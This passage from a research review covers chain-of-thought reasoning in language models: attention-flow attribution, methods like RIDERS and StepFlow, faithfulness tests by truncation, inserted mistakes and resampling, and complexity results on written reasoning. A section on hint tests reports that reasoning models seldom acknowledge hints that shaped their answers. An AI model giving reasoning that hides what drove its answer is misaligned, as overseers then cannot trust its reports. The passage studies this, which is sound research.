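| Best single instruction for the dataset | 56.7% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
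| Highest score for each question | 53.0% | 15.5% | 36.8% |
| Vote among the three highest scores | 59.7% | 19.3% | 42.4% |
| Vote among all nine | 52.5% | 17.1% | 12.6% |

The highest-scoring instruction was far more accurate than an average one, so the scores contain useful information. But using one fixed instruction for every question was even more accurate, and the method beat it only when it used voting. Comparing the method with a vote among the three instructions that do best overall would show whether choosing instructions separately for each question adds anything.

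The confidence factor may be one reason the highest score is not a better guide. If two instructions lead the model to use the question equally, the one that leaves it less confident in its answer gets the higher score.

Some instructions may have raised accuracy by making the model state its answer clearly rather than by improving its reasoning. Causal Judgement consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right, yet no instruction brought Llama 3 8B above 16.0%. Most of its outputs probably did not contain an answer in a form the scoring program recognised.

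Even if selecting instructions by flow worked perfectly, it would not show that flow produces correct answers. Changing the instruction changes the whole reasoning text, and flow might only indicate that the text is good, without causing the correct answer.

### Questions that reasoning makes the model get wrong

In *Focus on Your Question!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied commonsense questions that a model answers correctly without written reasoning but gets wrong with it, a problem they call "Toxic CoT". Averaged over five datasets, such questions made up 37% of Llama 2 13B's mistakes under chain-of-thought prompting. Even so, the model's overall accuracy was about the same with reasoning (60.4%) as without it (59.8%). If the two answers to each question were unrelated, the 37% would instead be around 60%, so some of these cases may be ordinary variation.

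Li and colleagues describe two ways chain-of-thought answers go wrong. In the first, the reasoning strays from the question. When asked what kind of status the bald eagle is given, the model wrote that the eagle is a symbol of America and answered "america" instead of "protection". In the second, the reasoning is sound but the answer doesn't follow from it. When asked what things metal is used to make, the model wrote that it makes tools and machines, but then chose a metal fabrication shop.

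To study the first kind of failure, the researchers gave the model the correct answer as a hint and had it write new reasoning for the same question. In both Llama 2 13B and Baichuan2-13B, less information flowed from the question to the original, faulty reasoning than to the new reasoning, and the gap was largest around the 15th layer. The question's difficulty cannot explain the gap because the question was the same both times. The researchers also scored the attention weights with integrated gradients, which should be less sensitive to the model's final confidence than a single gradient.

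The hint itself could have changed the flow, so Li and colleagues also generated hinted reasoning for questions the model had already answered correctly, and the flow changed less for those questions. This control is helpful but not decisive, because a hint probably changes the text less when the original reasoning was already correct.

For the second kind of failure, they added random noise to the model's internal vectors and measured the effect as the fraction of the answer's probability that was lost, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 is an effect of 0.75. In Llama 2 13B, noise in the first attention layer at the question and answer options had a large effect when the answer was correct and a small one when the answer had departed from the reasoning. This is a causal test of how much the answer depended on the question, but the two groups contained different questions, so difficulty could again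 explain the contrast.

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the failures with a method called RIDERS. While the model writes its reasoning, RIDERS gives a bonus to candidate words that attend more to the question. Before the model answers, it moves the question after the reasoning. Average accuracy rose 4.9 points over chain-of-thought prompting, from 60.4% to 65.3%, and the share of mistakes on questions that the model could answer directly fell from 37.1% to 13.5%. The paper's summary gives the accuracy gain as 5.5%, which matches the gain over answering without reasoning.

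The fall in that share is weak evidence by itself, because the method could produce it by making the model ignore its reasoning and return to its direct answers. This cannot be the full explanation, because overall accuracy is 65.3%, well above the 59.8% for direct answering.

The intervention raised accuracy, and when Li and colleagues repeated their measurements, the flow from the question had risen too. But the intervention also changed the wording of the reasoning and the order of the text. Its two parts did not work quite as their rationale predicts. On WinoGrande, a dataset of two-option questions, picking an option at random would repair about half of the cases in which the reasoning had departed from the question. The bonus designed for those cases repaired only 41.9% of them, while the swap repaired 58.1%.

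### Where the flow between steps breaks

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained to write long reasoning before a summary that contains the answer. Its method, Step-Saliency, applies the same kind of score to every token the model writes. It converts each token's scores to shares of their total, then averages the shares within each reasoning step.

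Taking shares removes the confidence problem. When the model writes a token with probability $p$, the factor $1-p$ multiplies all of that token's scores, so it cancels:

$$\frac{(1-p)\,S'_{t,j}}{\sum_k (1-p)\,S'_{t,k}} = \frac{S'_{t,j}}{\sum_k S'_{t,k}}$$

Here $S'$ is the score computed from the log-odds. Xu and colleagues also controlled for the question by comparing correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts.

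Incorrect responses showed two patterns. In the early layers, the model drew mostly on the step it was writing and its immediate neighbours, and little on the question or earlier steps. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning faded faster than in correct responses, and the summary drew mainly on itself and the last few steps. However, an early mistake could cause these patterns rather than result from them. After a mistake, the model may write a longer text or spend several steps on a dead end, which would change how much later steps draw on earlier text.

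Xu and colleagues therefore changed the flow directly with a method called StepFlow. While the model writes its reasoning, StepFlow guarantees the question a minimum share of attention, up to 15%, in the first quarter of the layers. For example, if the question has 5% and the reasoning text 85%, StepFlow changes these shares to 15% and 75%. While the model writes the summary, the reasoning text gets the guaranteed minimum instead. In the last quarter of the layers, StepFlow adds a small part of the previous step's content to the start of the next step.

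StepFlow raised accuracy in all 36 combinations of model setting and benchmark, by between 0.3 and 11.8 points. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, where a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 66.7%. The results for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning effort show what each part contributed:

| Version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
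|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Guaranteed attention only | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| Carried-over content only | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

The improvements on individual benchmarks are less certain than the paper suggests. For the AIME results in this table, Xu and colleagues give 95% intervals of 58.0–66.0% and 65.2–73.2%. The contest has only 30 problems, and these intervals are about as narrow as they would be if the 16 attempts at each problem were 16 different problems. The consistency of the gains across models is better evidence that StepFlow works.

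Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing that flow affects correctness, because the researchers change the model's internal flow while keeping the model, prompt and decoding settings the same. On the 2024 and 2025 contests together, StepFlow raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 63.8% to 70.6%. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gain, since using the same additional computation for longer reasoning raised accuracy only to 65.0%.

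There is also some evidence that carrying content forward helps only when the content comes from a real step. When Xu and colleagues placed the boundaries between steps at random, GPT-OSS-20B scored 66.8% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as with guaranteed attention alone.

Other arguments in the paper are weaker. Xu and colleagues say that StepFlow works best in the layers their diagnosis identified, but they only tested extending it to more layers, not moving it to the middle ones. By their classification, 72% of the mistakes that StepFlow corrected involved forgetting a premise or failing to carry a result forward. Without knowing how common such mistakes were among all errors, one can't tell whether StepFlow corrected them selectively. In one of their examples of a successful repair, the model calculates 0.833, which matches option C, and then answers B, which they mark as correct. They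 call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved".

Fan and colleagues' work on soft prompts includes a control that StepFlow lacks. When the reasoning seems to be going wrong, their method masks the soft-prompt token with the strongest flow to the rest of the text. This raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 65.5% to 67.6%, whereas masking a random token lowered it to 51.3%. The equivalent control for StepFlow would guarantee the same share of attention to an irrelevant passage instead of the question. The guarantee would also need to apply only while the model writes its reasoning, since the published version protects the question at that stage and the reasoning text later. If accuracy rose with the question protected but not with the irrelevant passage protected, that would show that using the question more during reasoning helps produce correct answers.

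## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning text

Using the question better while reasoning can improve a model's answer only if the answer depends on the reasoning text. Researchers test whether it does by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes, or having the model write part of it again.

### Dependence and disclosure

Reasoning faithfulness is how well the reasoning text reports what produced the answer. An answer can depend heavily on a text that leaves out something important. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, give the example of a model choosing whether 3! equals 3 or 6 (it equals 6, because 3! means 3 × 2 × 1). The user suggests 3, and the model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3. Suppose it would have chosen 6 if a researcher had replaced its reasoning with a correct calculation. The answer then depends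 on the text, but the text omits the suggestion that led to the mistake.

Reasoning text can also be accurate without affecting the answer. For example, a model asked to add 2 and 2 may compute 4 before it writes anything, then describe the addition correctly. Changing that description would not change the answer.

Whether the answer depends on the reasoning text matters more for the accuracy gain than whether the text shows all of the model's reasoning. If the answer doesn't depend on what the text says, the text's content can't raise accuracy, although the extra computation the model does while writing might still help. Text that leaves out steps can raise accuracy. For example, a model that writes "24% of 30% is 7.2%" without showing the multiplication can still use the 7.2% when it answers.

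### Cutting the text short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 reasoning texts for each question, averaging four sentences each. They then made the model answer after seeing none of a text, one sentence, two sentences, and so on.

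Their truncation score is the area above a curve that shows how often these early answers match the final one. If the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% after one, two, three and four sentences, the score is about 0.3, compared with 0 if the text never changed the answer.

In a related test, a second model added a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The first model originally multiplied the two and got 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the first model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

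| Questions | Truncation score | Score with added mistakes | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
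| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Lanham and colleagues were surprised to find little relationship between the truncation score and the accuracy gain. The correlation calculated from the table is 0.72 across all eight datasets, but about −0.1 without AQuA.

A weak relation makes sense, because reasoning can change an answer for better or worse:

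$$\text{gain} = P(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - P(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})$$

The accuracy gain from the reasoning text can't be larger than the share of answers the text changes, but it can be much smaller or negative. MMLU and HellaSwag have the same truncation score, yet reasoning raised accuracy on MMLU and lowered it on HellaSwag. On the three science sets, the text changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, so it could not have raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

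Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit comes from the text's meaning rather than from information hidden in its wording.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that these tests cannot distinguish a model that relies on its reasoning from one that relies on the question. A model that ignores an inserted mistake may have worked out the answer again from the question, which is easy when reasoning adds little accuracy, as in most of these question sets. In that case, ignoring the mistake shows that the model didn't need the reasoning text, but it doesn't show that the text misreported how the model reached its original answer.

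### Mistakes in easy and hard tasks

Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning text, and that models relied on it less for easier addition problems. One explanation for both results is that a model needs the text less when it can already do the task.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this idea with more than 20,000 altered reasoning texts from Gemma 2 9B and smaller numbers from two other models. They took texts in which a model had reached the correct answer in several steps, made one step wrong, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the mistake, with its ordinary accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

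| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends little on the reasoning text when the task is easy for the model, and more as the task becomes harder. Their best evidence comes from MMLU, where every subject has the same four-option format. Gemma followed 7.5% of the mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in a subject called global facts. The DeepSeek model, whose training emphasised reasoning, followed the fewest mistakes on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but slightly more than Gemma on GSM8K.

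A model's accuracy on a task doesn't fully predict how often it follows mistakes in the reasoning text. Llama answered 55.3% of GSM8K questions correctly and followed 12.4% of the mistakes, while Gemma answered 57.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly and followed 40.9%. The type of mistake could explain part of this difference, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two datasets.

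They therefore also tried each kind of mistake on the other kind of task. Gemma followed only 6.5% of false statements in GSM8K, and 64.5% of changed numbers in multistep arithmetic, one of the harder tasks. In a regression on all the Gemma results, task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of mistake for 0.8%. However, the regression measures difficulty by ranking four groups of tasks, so it counts any other difference between those groups as difficulty. The kind of mistake also mattered much more within multistep arithmetic, where Gemma followed 64.5% of changed numbers but only 18.6% of false statements.

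The labels are another source of uncertainty. Two people checked a sample of the continuations, and in the randomly chosen part they judged that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% in the paper's own labels. Their rates were 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K. The tasks still rank in the same order, but the gap between easy and hard tasks may be smaller than in the published figures.

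A model that ignores a mistake inserted into its reasoning on a GSM8K problem may still depend completely on the steps it writes afterwards. Suppose Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and a researcher changes one step to say that the cans hold 7 balls in total. The model may continue by writing that 2 × 3 is 6 and that 5 + 6 is 11, then answer 11. To find out whether it needed any written reasoning, the researcher would have to make it answer immediately. GSM8K produced some of the largest gains from chain-of-thought prompting in the tests by Sprague and colleagues, so for many models the reasoning on these problems is clearly more than decorative.

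### Writing a sentence again

An answer can depend much more on some sentences in a reasoning text than on others. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect text for each, with an average length of 144 sentences.

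One way to score a sentence's importance is to make the model answer just before and just after it, then measure how much the answers differ. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations mattered most. But an earlier choice of method may make a calculation inevitable. If the method involves converting a number to decimal, the model will probably do the conversion however it words the next sentence.

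Bogdan and colleagues therefore also resampled the text. To score a sentence $S$, they ran the model 100 times from the point just after $S$ and 100 times from the point just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They kept only the replacements $T$ whose meaning differed from that of $S$. The score compares the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = \sum_a p(a \mid T)\, \log \frac{p(a \mid T)}{p(a \mid S)}$$

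This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose that the model gives the answers 19 and 20 equally often after a replacement, but answers 19 in 90% of runs after the original sentence. The importance is

$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered most, including those in which the model retracts an earlier step. Calculations mattered less.

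In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The model's thirteenth sentence introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

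The two measures roughly correspond to direct and total influence. Having the model answer immediately measures what the text so far contributes by itself, while resampling a sentence also captures its effect on everything the model writes next. A planning sentence can therefore raise accuracy through its effect on later text, even if it contains no part of the answer.

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two other measures. They identified attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and found that these heads attended most to sentences about planning, doubt and checking. They also masked one sentence at a time, so that no later token could attend to it, and recorded how the probabilities of later tokens changed. Masking shows which sentences depend on which, and in the binary problem, for example, it linked a sentence about rechecking 20 to a later one about the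 conflict between 20 and 19.

All three measures support the same conclusion, but they correlate only modestly. The average rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for the attention heads and 0.20 for masking. Some disagreement is expected because masking measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position also affects how much attention it receives.

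The importance score has no sign, so a sentence that leads the model into a mistake can score as highly as one that corrects a mistake. The experiments also compare reasoning texts only with each other, not with standard prompting. They show that changing a sentence can change the answer, but not how much of the gain in accuracy comes from planning.

### Removing steps from a fixed text

Resampling requires hundreds of new reasoning texts for each sentence. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei and colleagues propose AttriCoT, which instead removes parts of the original text. It divides the question and response into units, such as sentences, and records how probable the later units are when each one is removed. A question of three units and a response of five would take eight runs of the model, plus one for the complete text if its probabilities are not already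 available.

Let $\ell_t$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in unit $t$, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the earlier unit $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. AttriCoT fits the linear model

$$\ell_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_i \beta_{i,t}\, m_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_{i,t}$ is the influence of unit $i$ on unit $t$. In the default version, each run leaves out a single unit, so without the optional penalty on large coefficients the best fit is just

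$$\beta_{i,t} = \ell_t(\text{complete text}) - \ell_t(\text{text without unit } i)$$

If removing "Ana flipped the coin" lowers the average log-probability of "The answer is no" from −0.1 to −1.3, the score is 1.2. This is leave-one-out removal, with the effect measured on every later unit as well as the answer. As usual with this method, both copies of a repeated result can score close to zero. A version that also removes pairs of units takes twice as many runs and did only slightly better in most tests.

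Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the masking method of Bogdan and colleagues on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed up to a fifth of the units, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much less probable the later text became. The table gives AttriCoT's advantage over the stronger version of the masking method, calculated from the published scores. The first three models were trained to reason using the outputs of a DeepSeek model.

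| Dataset | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| MATH500 | 13% | 16% | 17% | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 14% | 16% | 11% | 9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12% | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1% | 4% | 0.3% | −0.2% |

The paper's introduction gives an improvement of up to 15–30% on GSM8K, but the table shows 3–19%. AttriCoT did much better than asking a language model to rank the units, beating the best such ranking by 41–131% on GSM8K.

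AttriCoT's advantage over masking comes partly from the test's design. AttriCoT scores units by how much removing them lowers log-probability, and the test removes the highest-scoring units and measures how much log-probability falls. Masking measures a change in the whole distribution over next tokens, which is slightly different from what the test measures.

Wei and colleagues also compared the influence of the question's units with that of all earlier units. The question's relative influence was highest at the start of the response, then declined before rising again to a peak somewhere between the middle and about four fifths of the way through. They suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this.

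These scores show what made the wording of each step probable. A step can score highly because the next sentence repeats its words, even if the model would have reached the same answer without that step. AttriCoT can therefore show that parts of a text depend on each other, but a high score doesn't mean that a step made the answer correct.

### The influence of the last step

In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning steps of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 250 school maths problems in each of five languages. They used ContextCite, which removes 32 combinations of steps from each response and fits a linear model to the probability of the original answer. Because it often removes several steps together, it can detect the effect of a result that appears in more than one step, which removing steps one at a time would miss.

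In all five languages, the step with the highest score was most often the last one before the answer. Ferrao and colleagues measured the trend by fitting a straight line to the scores from the first step to the last. A steeper slope means later steps have more influence relative to earlier ones.

| Language | Accuracy | Slope in correct answers | Slope in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
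| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

Ferrao and colleagues report in their summary that the scores "excessively emphasize the final reasoning step, particularly in incorrect generations". The emphasis is stronger for incorrect generations in only three of the five languages, and the evidence from two of those is weak. In Bengali, the model got only nine problems right, and its responses averaged 1.04 steps, so the first step was usually also the last. In English, the researchers excluded 46% of the responses from the analysis for not following the required format. The difference in German is small.

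Whether the scores overemphasize the last step depends on what they should measure. In the tennis-ball problem, the last step might be "5 + 6 = 11". Without it, the model has to do the addition while answering, so the probability of 11 should fall. Removing the earlier step "2 × 3 = 6" changes little as long as the last step remains, even though the model needed the 6 to write it. The last step's high score is therefore a reasonable measure of its direct influence on the answer, but a poor guide to which step did most to produce that answer.

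The result fits a simple explanation of the accuracy gain, in which the model calculates the answer in the text and then copies it. Without the structured reasoning, accuracy was below 10% in every language, although that comparison also removed the eight worked examples. The model can copy a wrong result just as easily, so a strong dependence on the last step improves accuracy only if the earlier steps make that step correct.

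Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, similarly argue that leave-one-out removal and immediate answers can underrate early passages that work out what the problem means or explore a wrong approach. They use integrated gradients instead and find that 30–40% of the segments in long reasoning texts account for about 80% of the total score. This was true of both correct and incorrect texts, so concentrated influence is not a sign of good reasoning.

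Integrated gradients, like other gradient scores, hold the reasoning text fixed, so the researchers' claim that they include indirect influence is only partly right. The researchers' training experiments give some independent support for the scores. Models that learned only from segments selected with the help of these scores were up to 4.7% more accurate than models that learned from whole texts, and their outputs were up to 18% shorter. But a passage can be useful for training without having had much effect on the answer that followed it.

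### Hints that the text does not mention

Tests of disclosure add something to the prompt that is likely to influence the answer, then check whether the reasoning text mentions it. According to Parcalabescu and Frank, Turpin and colleagues (2023) suggested an answer to the model, or gave it worked examples in which the correct option was always A. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the addition changed the answer and the text did not mention this.

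Newer reasoning models also fail such tests. Jia and Mu report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that these models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

A model may not be able to report every influence on its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that it might not recognise the pattern in the examples, even though the pattern makes answer A more probable. The reasoning text still leaves out part of what produced the answer, but the omission doesn't show that the model noticed the pattern and concealed it.

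These results don't show that the answer is independent of the reasoning text either. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by the team that ran the truncation tests, agrees that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, but argues that the reasoning can be quite faithful for some combinations of task and model size.

A hint can affect the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. To separate these effects, a researcher could take the reasoning that the model wrote with the hint and place it after the same question without the hint. Suppose that the hint raises the share of answers that choose A from 20% to 80%. If the share is still 75% when the hint is removed but the reasoning is kept, most of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning. The answer would then depend strongly on text that does not mention the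 hint.

Reasoning text that omits an influence on the answer could still improve accuracy if that influence were helpful. For example, a similar problem in the training data might lead a model to choose the right method, even though the text never mentions that problem. The written calculation could still lead the model to the correct answer. The omission makes the text less useful for understanding how the model works, but it doesn't reduce the accuracy gain.

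### Comparing scores for the answer and the explanation

CC-SHAP, the measure that Parcalabescu and Frank propose, uses attribution scores to compare an answer with its explanation. It computes a Shapley value $\phi_j$ for each input token's contribution to the answer, then converts it to a signed share:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

It does the same for each token of the explanation and averages the results. The more closely the two sets of shares match, the higher the CC-SHAP score. If "flips" contributes most to the answer while "Ana" contributes most to the explanation, the score is low. Unlike the hint tests, the method doesn't require a researcher to edit the question or judge whether the explanation mentions a particular influence.

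Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input contributes to the explanation in much the same way as to the answer. This seems too strict. A model needs the name "Ana" to write "Ana flipped the coin", but the name makes no difference to whether the coin shows heads or tails. Even a perfect explanation would therefore depend on the name more than the answer does.

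They also say that CC-SHAP, like the tests based on editing and hints, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. By self-consistency they mean agreement between a model's answer and its explanation, not voting among sampled answers. A model might recall an answer through one internal process and write a calculation through another. If both processes draw on the same numbers in the question, the shares will match even though the calculation played no part in producing the answer.

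This objection is stronger for explanations that a model writes after it has answered. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes the text before the answer, so the text can affect the answer. Truncating or editing the text tests that effect directly. These tests can show that the answer depends on the text, but not that the text describes the model's internal process.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests. CC-SHAP agreed most with a test that inserts words into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions them when they change the answer. Chat models were more self-consistent than the base models they came from. Parcalabescu and Frank did not find a relation between self-consistency and model size, but they did not rule one out. Because the tests disagree so much,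 a claim that a model's reasoning is faithful means little without the name of the test.

CC-SHAP is poorly suited to explaining the accuracy gain. If a model answers by reading its own statement that the coin shows tails, "flips" may have a large influence on the text but little direct influence on the answer. The word's shares of influence on the text and on the answer then won't match, and the score will be low even though the answer depended entirely on the text. A model that ignores its text and works out the answer directly from "flips" could score higher.

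## Extra computation and stored intermediate results

Written reasoning could make answers more accurate by giving a model more computation before it answers, or by letting it record intermediate results, such as "the coin now shows tails". It usually does both. Researchers can partly separate the two effects by having a model write meaningless tokens, which add computation without recording any result in words.

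### How writing adds steps

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the same position or an earlier one. So before Llama 3.1 8B picks its first token, it can't perform a chain of dependent calculations longer than 32 layers, however long the question is.

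Picking a token avoids this limit because the top layer's result becomes part of the input to the bottom layer. If a network with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before its answer, the longest chain has $L(T+1)$ layers. For Llama 3.1 8B with 100 tokens of reasoning, that is 3,232 layers. Each token is chosen from about 128,000 options, so it carries at most 17 bits of information, which is more than enough for a partial result such as "tails".

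Suppose a coin starts heads up and 1,000 people in turn either flip it or leave it alone. Let $s_k$ be 0 if the coin shows heads after person $k$ and 1 if it shows tails, and let $f_k$ be 1 if person $k$ flips it and 0 otherwise. Then

$$s_k = (s_{k-1} + f_k) \bmod 2$$

A model with 32 layers can't apply this rule 1,000 times in a row if it has to answer at once. If it writes down the coin's state after each person, it can apply the rule once per written word, using only the last state and the next person's action.

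A model might not need to write down the coin's state after each person's turn, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. An attention head that gives every person equal weight can compute the fraction who flipped the coin, and later layers can work out whether the number of flips was odd. The difficulty is precision, since among 1,000 people, 500 flips and 501 flips give fractions that differ by only 0.001. Order does matter when five cups swap places 1,000 times, so counting the swaps doesn't reveal where each cup ends up.

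### What the theorems prove

In complexity theory, researchers classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input length $n$. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, applied this to yes-or-no problems. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer. They prove that

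$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side contains the problems that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer with a tape for memory, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side contains those it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of tape. Written tokens therefore add at least as much power as the same number of machine steps.

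In the proof of the left half, each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes, and whether it moves left or right. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the current cell, then looks for the last token that records a write to that cell. Attention computes averages, so at token $i$ it gives $q/i$ instead of the sum $q$, and the same cell has different values at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by normalising the pair $(q/i, 1/i)$ to a fixed length. Cell 3 gives $(0.3, 0.1)$ at token 10 and $(0.15, 0.05)$ at token 20, but the two pairs are identical after normalising, so an attention head can match them.

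The transformer in this proof is somewhat idealised. The precision of its numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Each attention head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and gives the others no weight. No token can attend to itself, and the network can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole. The right half of the result does not need the last three assumptions.

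In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make the more realistic assumption that precision stays constant. They prove that a fixed-depth transformer that writes $T$ tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ logic gates can. Each written token can be thought of as holding the output of one gate. The network's internal vectors must grow with the logarithm of the input length, so the theorem describes a family of networks of increasing width.

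The two sets of results compare as follows:

| Tokens written before the answer | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Constant precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with memory of about $\log n$ | Still only AC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do | The same |
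| A power of $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Everything that polynomial-size circuits can do |

AC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates. TC⁰ also allows gates that detect whether more than half of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the number of tokens it writes.

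The coin illustrates stepwise computation well but is a poor example of a problem that requires it. Deciding whether the number of flips is odd is outside AC⁰, so under the constant-precision assumption a transformer can't answer correctly for every length without writing intermediate results. But the problem is in TC⁰, so slightly more numerical precision removes the obstacle. Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough in practice. The five cups are a better example. Tracking them is outside AC⁰, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that it is outside TC⁰ too. A transformer can track them by writing about one token per swap. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the result, the alternative is a network with proportionally more layers.

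### From possible networks to trained ones

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model uses its reasoning text as working memory. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, while the coin-flip questions in the 2023 study by Wu and colleagues involved only two people. Even a shallow network can perform two sequential steps, so a shortage of layers does not explain any errors GPT-J made on these questions under standard prompting.

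The same caution applies to short reasoning texts. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete problem that about $\log n$ written steps would help solve, yet a few sentences of reasoning raise accuracy on many school maths problems. A little writing may help a real model because the model never learned to do in one pass everything its layers could in principle compute.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on large amounts of artificial data for four tasks. Three of the tasks seem to require steps in order, such as composing permutations or squaring a number repeatedly. On these, transformers that wrote out intermediate steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers, while those that did not needed many layers or failed altogether.

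Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, prove that a network can learn through training to solve one simple problem in steps. The network sees examples of a linear rule and must recover the rule's hidden weights. Without written steps, the best one-layer network makes a single correction to its starting guess of zero. When there are about as many examples as weights, this correction covers on average half the distance to the right answer. With written steps, the network can keep refining its estimate. If each step halves the remaining error and the true weight is 10, the estimates run 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on. Huang and colleagues prove that training produces a network that recovers the weights almost exactly.

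But the training data contained the correct estimate at every step, and the network had one layer and a simplified form of attention. A language model learns from ordinary text, where the steps are often missing or wrong.

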